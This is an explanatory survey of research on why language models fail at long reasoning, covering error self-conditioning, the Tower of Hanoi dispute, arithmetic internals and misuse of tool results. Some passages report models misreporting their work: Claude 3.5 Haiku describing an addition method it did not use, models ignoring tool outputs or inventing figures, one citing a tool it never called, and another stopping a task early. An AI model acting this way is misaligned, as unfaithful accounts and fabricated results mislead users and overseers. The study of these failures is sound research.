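The drop in accuracy might come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models still did worse than at the start when the history had no errors, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

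The larger models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, also got worse as the errors in the history increased, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a transcript full of wrong totals will probably continue with another wrong total.

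However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% so soon. Task accuracy counts only runs without a mistake so far, and those runs contain no errors for the model to imitate. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, when it makes the run less likely to recover. This is important for agents, whose early mistakes are often reversible.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that it appears in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld's household tasks. These figures are rough, and they include inefficient plans caused by earlier errors, so some of the failures belong at least partly to the meta-level.

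### Thinking before answering

The Qwen3 models can also write out their thinking before each answer. With thinking on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for right answers instead of probable continuations. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. Some evidence supports the second reason, because a model without thinking also lasted longer when the researchers removed all but the most recent turns. Removing old turns works for a running total, since the latest total contains everything the model needs from them, but it would fail on a task that depends on something from much earlier.

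Telling models to check their previous total was less successful. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and searched for the largest number of words it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. Models that reason before answering did far better. The last column below uses the horizon formula to convert each result into an error rate.

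| | Steps in one turn | Equivalent constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These rates count only the errors left in the answer, because a model that thinks can correct a mistake before it answers. The threshold is also stricter than the 50% used for Qwen3-32B. If the formula held, GPT-5 would reach about 6,800 steps at a 50% threshold.

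This test might be unusually easy because a list of numbers can be added in any order and in separate groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated it with small matrices to multiply, which is harder to do in parallel. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. As before, thinking helped substantially.

### The Tower of Hanoi

These results bear on a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size.

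Their best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of *n* disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the list.

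Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, was almost perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and solved almost nothing beyond that. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt. To move *n* disks, the algorithm moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and moves the *n* − 1 on top of it, applying the same procedure to each smaller stack. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found this surprising, since following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one, and concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

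Sinha and colleagues read the result as a failure of execution. The models follow a correct plan for many moves before they go wrong, so they must already have had one, and supplying it again wouldn't help. On this reading, the experiment shows a limit on object-level computation and gives little evidence about whether the models can plan.

The abruptness of the collapse doesn't count against this reading. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small constant error rate produces a steep fall:

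| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99% per move | Chance of no error at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, treat a sudden fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which raises the accuracy per move to the power of the number of moves, predicts a sudden fall for any model that makes occasional mistakes.

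A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the results either, because it can't make a model succeed almost every time with five disks and fail almost every time with eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk, the first error should come at about the same point in both cases.

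Shojaee and colleagues cite a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in response to the suggestion that the models already knew the algorithm. In this puzzle, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones, separated by a gap, have to change places. Supplying an algorithm made no difference here either. But that algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search for a solution. This makes the Checker Jumping result much weaker evidence about execution than the Tower of Hanoi result.

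### Output limits

Several researchers replied that the experiment had caused the failures. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argues that the models ran out of tokens or stopped early to save them. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one. Someone who repeated the test also saw a model write that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long".

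Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks from a revised version. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen grants that the collapse comes well before the limit, attributing it to models cutting their answers short unnecessarily. That would explain incomplete lists of moves, but not why Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 or 50.

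Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the space explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then started a new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

They conclude that limits on output were only part of the problem and that the model's reasoning also failed. This experiment can't show where the reasoning failed, because they didn't supply the algorithm and the model had to work out what to do from the middle of the game. A second version, in which two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, is more informative. The copies struggled with four or more disks. In most of these runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They carried out each move properly, so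 the failure was in planning.

### Crossings that nobody could make

In another Apple puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen noticed that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted every one as a failure.

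They removed the impossible cases in the revision and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. This is a good reply, and it also shows that the river puzzle tests something different from the Tower of Hanoi. A model with 99% accuracy per step would complete 11 steps about 90% of the time, so accumulated slips can't explain the failures. The models failed to find a safe sequence or to check the rule.

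Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs in a four-person boat, which takes about 200 crossings. But it had trouble with four pairs in a three-person boat, and even more trouble with five pairs.

The two boat sizes differ in how hard the plan is to find. In a four-person boat, one pair can ferry the others across a pair at a time without separating anyone from their agent, and once the model has found this pattern, it only has to repeat it. A three-person boat has no pattern this simple, so the model has to search among many crossings that break the rule. Here the model found it easy to carry out a long plan but hard to find a short one, the opposite of what happened with the Tower of Hanoi. So the word "collapse", as Shojaee and colleagues use it, covers failures of both planning and execution.

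### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also had the models write a function, in the programming language Lua, that would print the moves for fifteen disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote the function with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise figures. The model still has to produce the plan, but a computer executes it, as in PAL.

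Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describe similar cases with the river puzzle. Without tools, o4-mini failed to get five pairs across in a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable crossings logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs in a four-person boat. Its first plan was wrong, but it ran a simulation, found the fault and switched to a different method. GPT-4o, with the same tool, also began with a faulty plan, but it used Python to carry it out and submitted an invalid solution.

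Both models could run programs without error, so they differed at the meta-level, where only one tested its plan. These are individual case studies, so they can't show how often either model would behave this way.

Shojaee and colleagues object that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could write the program from memory. This is very plausible for the Tower of Hanoi, because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise, so Lawsen's test can't show that the models could have devised the algorithm themselves.

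But the objection doesn't make the original interpretation right. A model that remembers the right algorithm still has the right plan. If it can write that algorithm as a program but makes mistakes when it lists the moves, its problem is in execution. Khan and colleagues' o4-mini case is somewhat harder to attribute to recall, since the model rejected its first method after testing it, although river-crossing puzzles are also well known.

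### Why the errors accumulate

Raju and Netrapalli (*A Model of Errors in Transformers*, 2026) gave the ten disks in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle random labels so that a model couldn't recite a memorised list of moves. They also supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. At each move, the model writes the move's number in binary and finds the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100. Its last 1 is in the third place, so the third-smallest disk moves.

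The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still fell as the number of moves grew, and eventually collapsed. The models didn't have to find a method and couldn't rely on a familiar answer, so this result is better evidence of an execution failure than the results from Apple's version of the test.

Raju and Netrapalli propose that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism with which a model picks out the relevant parts of earlier text. Slight inaccuracies in attention build up as the task gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, which reflects the amount of noise, and *q*, which reflects how many kinds of wrong token are plausible. When *q* = 2, it reduces to

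accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task.

This curve stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. If accuracy is 50% at 100 steps, the formula gives 94% at 50 steps and 16% at 200, whereas a constant error rate gives 71% and 25%. The longer plateau fits the Apple results better, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and failed with a few more.

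Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted most of the results well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt required one method, the formula fitted again. A close fit doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. But Raju and Netrapalli correctly predicted from the theory that there would be fewer errors if each digit carried a label for its place. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers written as polynomials, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the usual prompt.

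### One step at a time

If errors build up within a long answer, a developer can split the work across many short answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. It answers the objection that a short program could solve the puzzle by stating that the purpose is to test how far a system built on language models can go.

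The method gives each move to a separate model call and samples several answers, until one leads all the others by a set number of votes. Suppose that a model gets a step wrong 8% of the time and that all the wrong votes agree. With a required lead of three, the wrong answer wins only about once in 1,500 votes:

1 / (1 + (0.92/0.08)³) ≈ 0.0007.

A larger lead reduces errors further. This success is due to the whole system, since software divides the task, counts the votes and passes each position to the next call.

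Voting helps only if the model is usually right. If it gets a step wrong 60% of the time, the same vote selects the wrong answer in 77% of cases. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this happens in practice. It supplied the solution strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, allowed no tools, and asked for one move and the resulting position in each call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors. But once the puzzle was large enough, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few steps, and a single such step stops the whole run however many votes the system collects.

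Their strategy for Checker Jumping identifies a safe move in each position, unlike the search procedure in the Apple study. Most of the remaining errors were in updating the board. For instance, o4-mini would choose the right move but omit one checker from a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new position.

In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, most of o4-mini's errors were wrong moves, even though it had been given the strategy. A model with a strategy still has to decide how to apply a general rule to each position, and whether that counts as planning or execution depends on how the two are defined. Sinha and colleagues' task avoids this ambiguity because it specifies each item to look up.

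Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model do slightly more in each call. When its answers to a single step disagree, their system has it produce the next eight steps, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and combines the votes. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two steps earlier. This looks like the reverse of self-conditioning, with correct recent steps making the next one more likely to be correct. Removing the history entirely prevents past errors from affecting later steps, but this result shows that it also removes the benefit of past correct steps.

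With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of Checker Jumping puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, whereas single-step calls had stopped working beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved all of its puzzles with 15 of each colour. These take 255 moves, as many as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

### Where newer models stand

Stronger models fail at higher difficulty levels than earlier ones did, but some 2026 results still show them failing. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle without tools. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth difficulty level. GPT-5 Pro failed there but solved logic problems up to the sixth level, so failure on one puzzle is weak evidence about a model's reasoning in general. The study's "collapse" category also includes incomplete or wrongly formatted answers, which raises Lawsen's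 problem again of distinguishing a model that can't solve a puzzle from one that has decided to stop.

None of these scores shows the limit of what current models can do. Pushkin and Abbé ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, and more capable models have appeared since. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks, in which a single invalid move would have made a plan fail.

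## Formulating a calculation and doing it inside one model

When a model sets up a calculation and does it without a tool call in between, the answer may be the only evidence of which step went wrong. For example, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. If the model's answer is $600, it probably set up the wrong calculation by multiplying 12 by 50 without converting minutes to hours. If the answer is $9, the model may have set up the right calculation but made an arithmetic error.

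In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025), Cheng, Cao and colleagues separated the two skills by asking each question in four forms. ("CoT" is chain of thought, and this is a different group from the one that measured tool necessity.)

| Test | What the model reads | Correct answer | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much did she earn? | 10 | Both |
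| Arithmetic | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | Calculating |
| Formulation with numbers | The original question, with an instruction to give only the expression | 12 × (50/60) | Formulating |
| Formulation with symbols | Weng earns $*x* an hour and works *y* minutes. How much did she earn? | *x* × (*y*/60) | Formulating |

Formulating is the meta-level skill here, and calculating is the object-level one.

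### Which skill was weaker

Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. On GSM8K, where problems take two to eight steps, models that had to answer without a chain of thought were better at writing expressions than at evaluating them. Using a chain of thought helped mostly with the arithmetic. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

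| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Formulation with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Formulation with symbols | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The gains also put an upper limit on arithmetic accuracy without a chain of thought. Llama 3 8B gained 64.8 points, so it can't have scored above 35.2% without one, but it wrote 45.7% of the symbolic expressions correctly. The gap is much wider for Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored at most 41.8% on arithmetic and 76.8% on symbolic formulation.

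Llama 3 8B had room to gain 54.3 points on symbolic formulation but gained only a fifth of that, so a lack of room doesn't explain its small gain. On arithmetic, it gained at least 65% of the points available.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were limited overwhelmingly by arithmetic. This conclusion fits the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model better than Llama 3 8B, which was poor at both formulating calculations and doing them. If its symbolic score is a fair guide, Llama would have gotten more than half of the questions wrong even with a perfect calculator.

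The tests don't separate the skills completely, either. One GSM8K problem, in its symbolic form, has red chickens that lay *x* eggs a day and white chickens that lay *y*. Jerry collects *z* eggs a day and has *u* more white chickens than red. The number of red chickens, *r*, satisfies

*xr* + *y*(*r* + *u*) = *z*,

but the test wants a formula for the answer, which is (*z* − *uy*)/(*x* + *y*). A model therefore has to set up the equation and also rearrange it, and in Bundy's terms each rearrangement is an object-level step. Some of the "formulation" errors may have been errors in algebra.

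The scoring seems sound enough for differences this large. GPT-4o mini graded the symbolic answers, and its grades matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 120. Replacing the usual letters with random ones lowered Llama 3 8B's score only from 45.7% to 41.0%.

On SVAMP, an easier set of problems, the order often reversed for the small models. Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were often better at evaluating expressions than at writing them. Each problem takes one operation, but many include irrelevant numbers. In one example, Paco has 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones, eats 14 sweet and 9 salty, and the model has to find how many salty cookies are left. The calculation is only 26 − 9, and the difficulty is in picking those two numbers. Which skill is weaker therefore depends on the problem as well as the model.

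### Activation patching

Even if a model does well on separate tests of the two skills, it may not use them one after the other when it answers the original question. To find out whether it does, Cheng and colleagues used activation patching on the models' hidden states. Unlike the probes for tool need, this method tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state.

The method starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Emma has 5 apples and buys 3" (answer 8) and "Emma has 5 apples and eats 3" (answer 2). The researcher runs the model on the "buys" prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the "eats" prompt but, at one layer, replaces the last token's hidden state with the saved one. The later layers continue from the replacement. If the answer moves from 2 towards 8, the copied state must have carried information that makes the model add. Repeating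 this for every layer shows where that information becomes important.

To measure the effect, let *D* be the model's score for "8" as the next token minus its score for "2". Then

effect = (*D*(patched) − *D*(eats)) / (*D*(buys) − *D*(eats)).

If *D* is 6 on the "buys" prompt, −4 on the "eats" prompt and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch moved *D* halfway from its "eats" value to its "buys" value. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change *D*, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the "buys" value.

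These two prompts share their numbers, so comparing them locates the operation in the model. Comparing prompts with the same operation but different numbers, such as 5 + 3 and 11 + 7, locates the operands and the calculation. Cheng and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows the words each state makes most likely.

Both methods gave the same sequence in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The operation appeared at the last token around layers 13 and 14, the operands arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation followed from layer 18. Attention brought in the operation and the operands from earlier tokens. The calculation happened mainly in the feed-forward part of each layer, which works on one token at a time. The two Qwen models examined had the same order at later layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the operation appeared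 around layers 18 to 20 and the calculation began around layer 22 or 23.

### Moving an operation into another problem

If the operation really is separate from the numbers, it should be possible to move it into a different problem. Cheng and colleagues copied hidden states from a problem that amounts to 5 + 3 into one that amounts to 11 − 7:

| Layer copied | What it should carry | Answer that became more likely |
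|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition, without the numbers | 18, which is 11 + 7 |
| 15–16 | Addition and the numbers 5 and 3 | 8, while 18 became less likely |
| 18 | The calculation itself | 8, now almost certain |

The 18 is the most informative result because it is not the answer to either problem. The model could only have reached it by applying one problem's operation to the other's numbers.

In another version, the source problem used only letters and had the answer *x* − *y*. When the researchers copied its hidden state into a problem that amounts to 5 + 3, the model's prediction changed from 8 to 2, as if the problem had been 5 − 3. The source contained no numbers, so the patch could not have carried one over. The transfer worked even when the two stories were unrelated, and patching from symbolic multiplication and division problems also changed the answers to addition problems. The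 researchers took the hidden state when the model was about to write "*x*", so the state already held the operation before it appeared in the text.

This is much better evidence of two separable stages than the test scores are, but it comes only from problems with one or two steps and whole numbers up to 50. For a one-step problem, the whole plan is a choice of operation and the order of two numbers. The two-step evidence comes only from the Qwen models, because Llama 3 8B solved only 16.5% of those problems. The study did not examine the internals of a model solving an eight-step GSM8K problem, and planning a sequence of steps may work differently from choosing between plus and minus.

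The order of the stages can also depend on how researchers look for them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, studied GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from 2022, on bare sums such as 143 + 81. When they turned its hidden states into words, the operands appeared at around layer 21 on average and the plus sign only at layer 37, the reverse of the order in Llama. But when they swapped in part of layer 14 from a subtraction problem, the probability of the right answer dropped by more than 30%, so the network was using the operation long before it could be read as a "+". The prompts also stated the operation, so the model didn't have to infer it from a story.

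A larger and more recent model shows a similar progression. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. They used a technique that finds the words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write later. Partway through the copied sentence, they found "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the model's output.

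Other tests show that the model uses intermediate results of this kind. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states, the answer changed from 8 to 6. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts that such models have a kind of working memory for intermediate values. But the instruction in the 3² − 2 example supplied the expression, so that example shows the model carrying out a calculation, not formulating one.

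### How a model adds

After a model has identified the operation as addition, it still has to compute the sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable copy of the network out of "features", units that respond to recognisable things such as a number ending in 6, and traced which features influenced which others.

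The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table of one-digit sums to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer. The estimate was off by 3, but this was close enough because the next nearest candidate, 85, is 7 away from 92.

The model evidently uses the same object-level machinery for other purposes. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. They leave open how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition, which is the meta-level half of the problem.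 They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Researchers studying other models describe addition differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama models, found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of imperfect rules that each make the right answer somewhat more likely. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions. It also mentions a proposal that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, like the hand of a clock, and concludes that nobody yet has a unified account. These descriptions may be compatible. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that rules of thumb and exact calculation can coexist in one model.

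### The model's own account

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too. They found the same features as before, for a rough estimate and a final digit, and no sign of the method the model had described.

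Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. Nothing in that training would make the model's explanation of a calculation match how it did the calculation.

The model's reply was right about the plan, which was to add 36 and 59, but wrong about how the model did the addition. This is one example, and the tracing method captures only part of what the network does, so it can't rule out undetected carrying. But the reply isn't evidence of carrying, because a model trained on enough school textbooks wouldGive the same explanation anyway. It would not count as introspection under the definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which requires a self-description to be accurate and to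 derive from the internal state it describes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can bring explanations closer to the real process.

The research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may help explain the mismatch. It found that the model can report a small part of what its hidden states contain, but that much more goes on that it can't report. A model could then report an intermediate result such as "nine" without being able to report how it arrived at it. Asking the model afterwards is a poor way to find out why a sum went wrong.

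### Errors near a carry

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. The question gave both the operation and the numbers, so any wrong answer came from the object-level computation. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run Python.

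Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds as if one number had shifted a few places to the side. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. The other is a carry error in a column that adds up to exactly 9 or 10. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, and the model might wrongly carry a 1 and start its answer with a 3. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, and the model might miss the carry and start with a 2.

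Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for the carry errors. A model writes a sum from left to right, so it needs to know about a carry before it has written the digits that cause it. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column makes 5, the tens 14 and the units 11. The pressure to carry into the hundreds is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51,

and dropping the fraction gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 6. (The sum is 651.) Wen and colleagues found that the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, vary smoothly with this quantity instead of switching between whole carries. They propose that the model estimates it with some noise and then rounds down. An estimate slightly off 1.51 does no harm, but a true value of 0.98 could easily come out as 1.02 and produce a carry that shouldn't be there.

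This fits the errors that Bie and colleagues found. When someone adds two numbers, a column that totals 9 puts the pressure on the next column between 0.9 and 1, and a column that totals 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1. These are the cases closest to the threshold. The two groups used different models and different sums, so the agreement is only suggestive.

When Qwen3-4B wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could also often recover the correct one from the hidden state, and they used this to correct many of the model's errors. A wrong digit in the output therefore doesn't show that the network lacked the right one.

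Changing a carry inside a model has proved harder than reading it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from each stage of its training. Dalton could read the carries from its hidden states with probes. Dalton then patched in states from matched problems with the opposite carry, which should have changed only one digit of the answer. In the main test, this produced the predicted answer in none of 64 cases, and a method that learns which part of the state to swap reached 12.5% at best. Patching did move an operation between problems in Llama 3 8B. Olmo may spread the carry over many places, or Dalton may have patched the wrong ones.

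Carries that the model writes down are easier to test, because an experimenter can stop it from attending to them. Hiding a step that used a carry did little more harm than hiding a random step. Hiding both that step and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, changed significantly more answers than hiding a random pair of steps, at least in the final version of the model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. Other digits changed too, so the lost carry may not be the only cause. Dalton also gave each version's written working to the others, and they all answered most accurately from the final version's working.

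These results suggest why a chain of thought helped so much with arithmetic in the word problems. Once a model has written an intermediate result, it can read it back from the text instead of working it out again within its layers. But the benefit was much smaller in Dalton's experiment. The final version gained 6.2 percentage points on the sums that it finished both with and without written working.

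## What a model does with the result a tool returns

When a calculator does the arithmetic, the model receives the right answer as text but can still misuse it. Deciding what a result shows is meta-level work that the model does after the tool has finished. Suppose a data tool returns an enrolment rate of 98. The model can ignore the result and give a different figure, or it can report 98 but add that the rate rose from 95 the year before, which no tool returned. A model asked to prove a claim can run code on a few hundred cases and present the output as a proof. The tool call is correct in each example, so a benchmark that grades only calls would miss these errors.

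### Ignored results and invented details

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of the questions, the model needs a tool, and the tool's answer contradicts what the model probably remembers. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the training text suggests about $180. If the model answers $180, it can't have taken the figure from the tool. The other 250 are controls that ask for general knowledge, such as how a calculation works. The same tools are available, but the model should answer without them.

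When a question needs a tool, the answer gets one of four labels. Clean use means the model called the expected tool and its answer reflects the result. Tool-Skip means no valid call ran. Result-Ignore means the call ran but the answer doesn't reflect the result, and Output-Fabrication means the answer adds specific data that the tool never returned. On a control question, any call counts as Unnecessary-Tool-Use. A simple program and two language models label each answer, and the majority decides.

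The table gives percentages for six of the models. The first four columns cover the 750 questions that need a tool, and the last covers the controls.

| | Clean use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool on a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
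| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok 4.3 had the highest rate of clean use, 86.33%, although its lead over the next model was within the margin of error. Skipped tools made up most of the failures for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, so the other models usually failed before they had a result to misuse. But the Tool-Skip label also covers refusals and calls that the model wrote as ordinary text, which the software couldn't run. Both of the language models that label the answers also had instructions to use it when a model called the wrong tool. Some of the skipped tools may therefore reflect trouble with the format or a poor choice of tool.

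GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3.6-27B have almost the same rate of clean use, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored about eight times as many results. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the result on 30% of the questions that needed a tool. Since it made a valid call on only 79% of them, it ignored about 38% of the results it received. It also called a tool on 98% of the controls, so calling tools readily is no sign that a model will use the results. Model size doesn't explain how often models call tools on the controls, because Llama 3.1 70B did so on 78% of them and Qwen2.5-72B on none.

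Invented details were rare, at most 2.4% for any model. The strangest case was glm-4-9b, a small model that Soni left out of the ranking. It never made a working tool call, but several of its answers named a tool as their source and gave plausible figures.

It is hard to label whether a model ignored a result. The program checks for the exact value, so it can fail an answer that rounds or rephrases it. By the program's count alone, Grok 4.3's rate of clean use was 80.7%. The three labellers agreed moderately on Result-Ignore (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). By the program's count, the typical model, excluding the two Llamas, ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that in finance, remembered prices and ratios compete more strongly with the tool. That is plausible, but the labellers also agreed least in finance, so part of the gap may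 come from the labelling.

### Code in place of an argument

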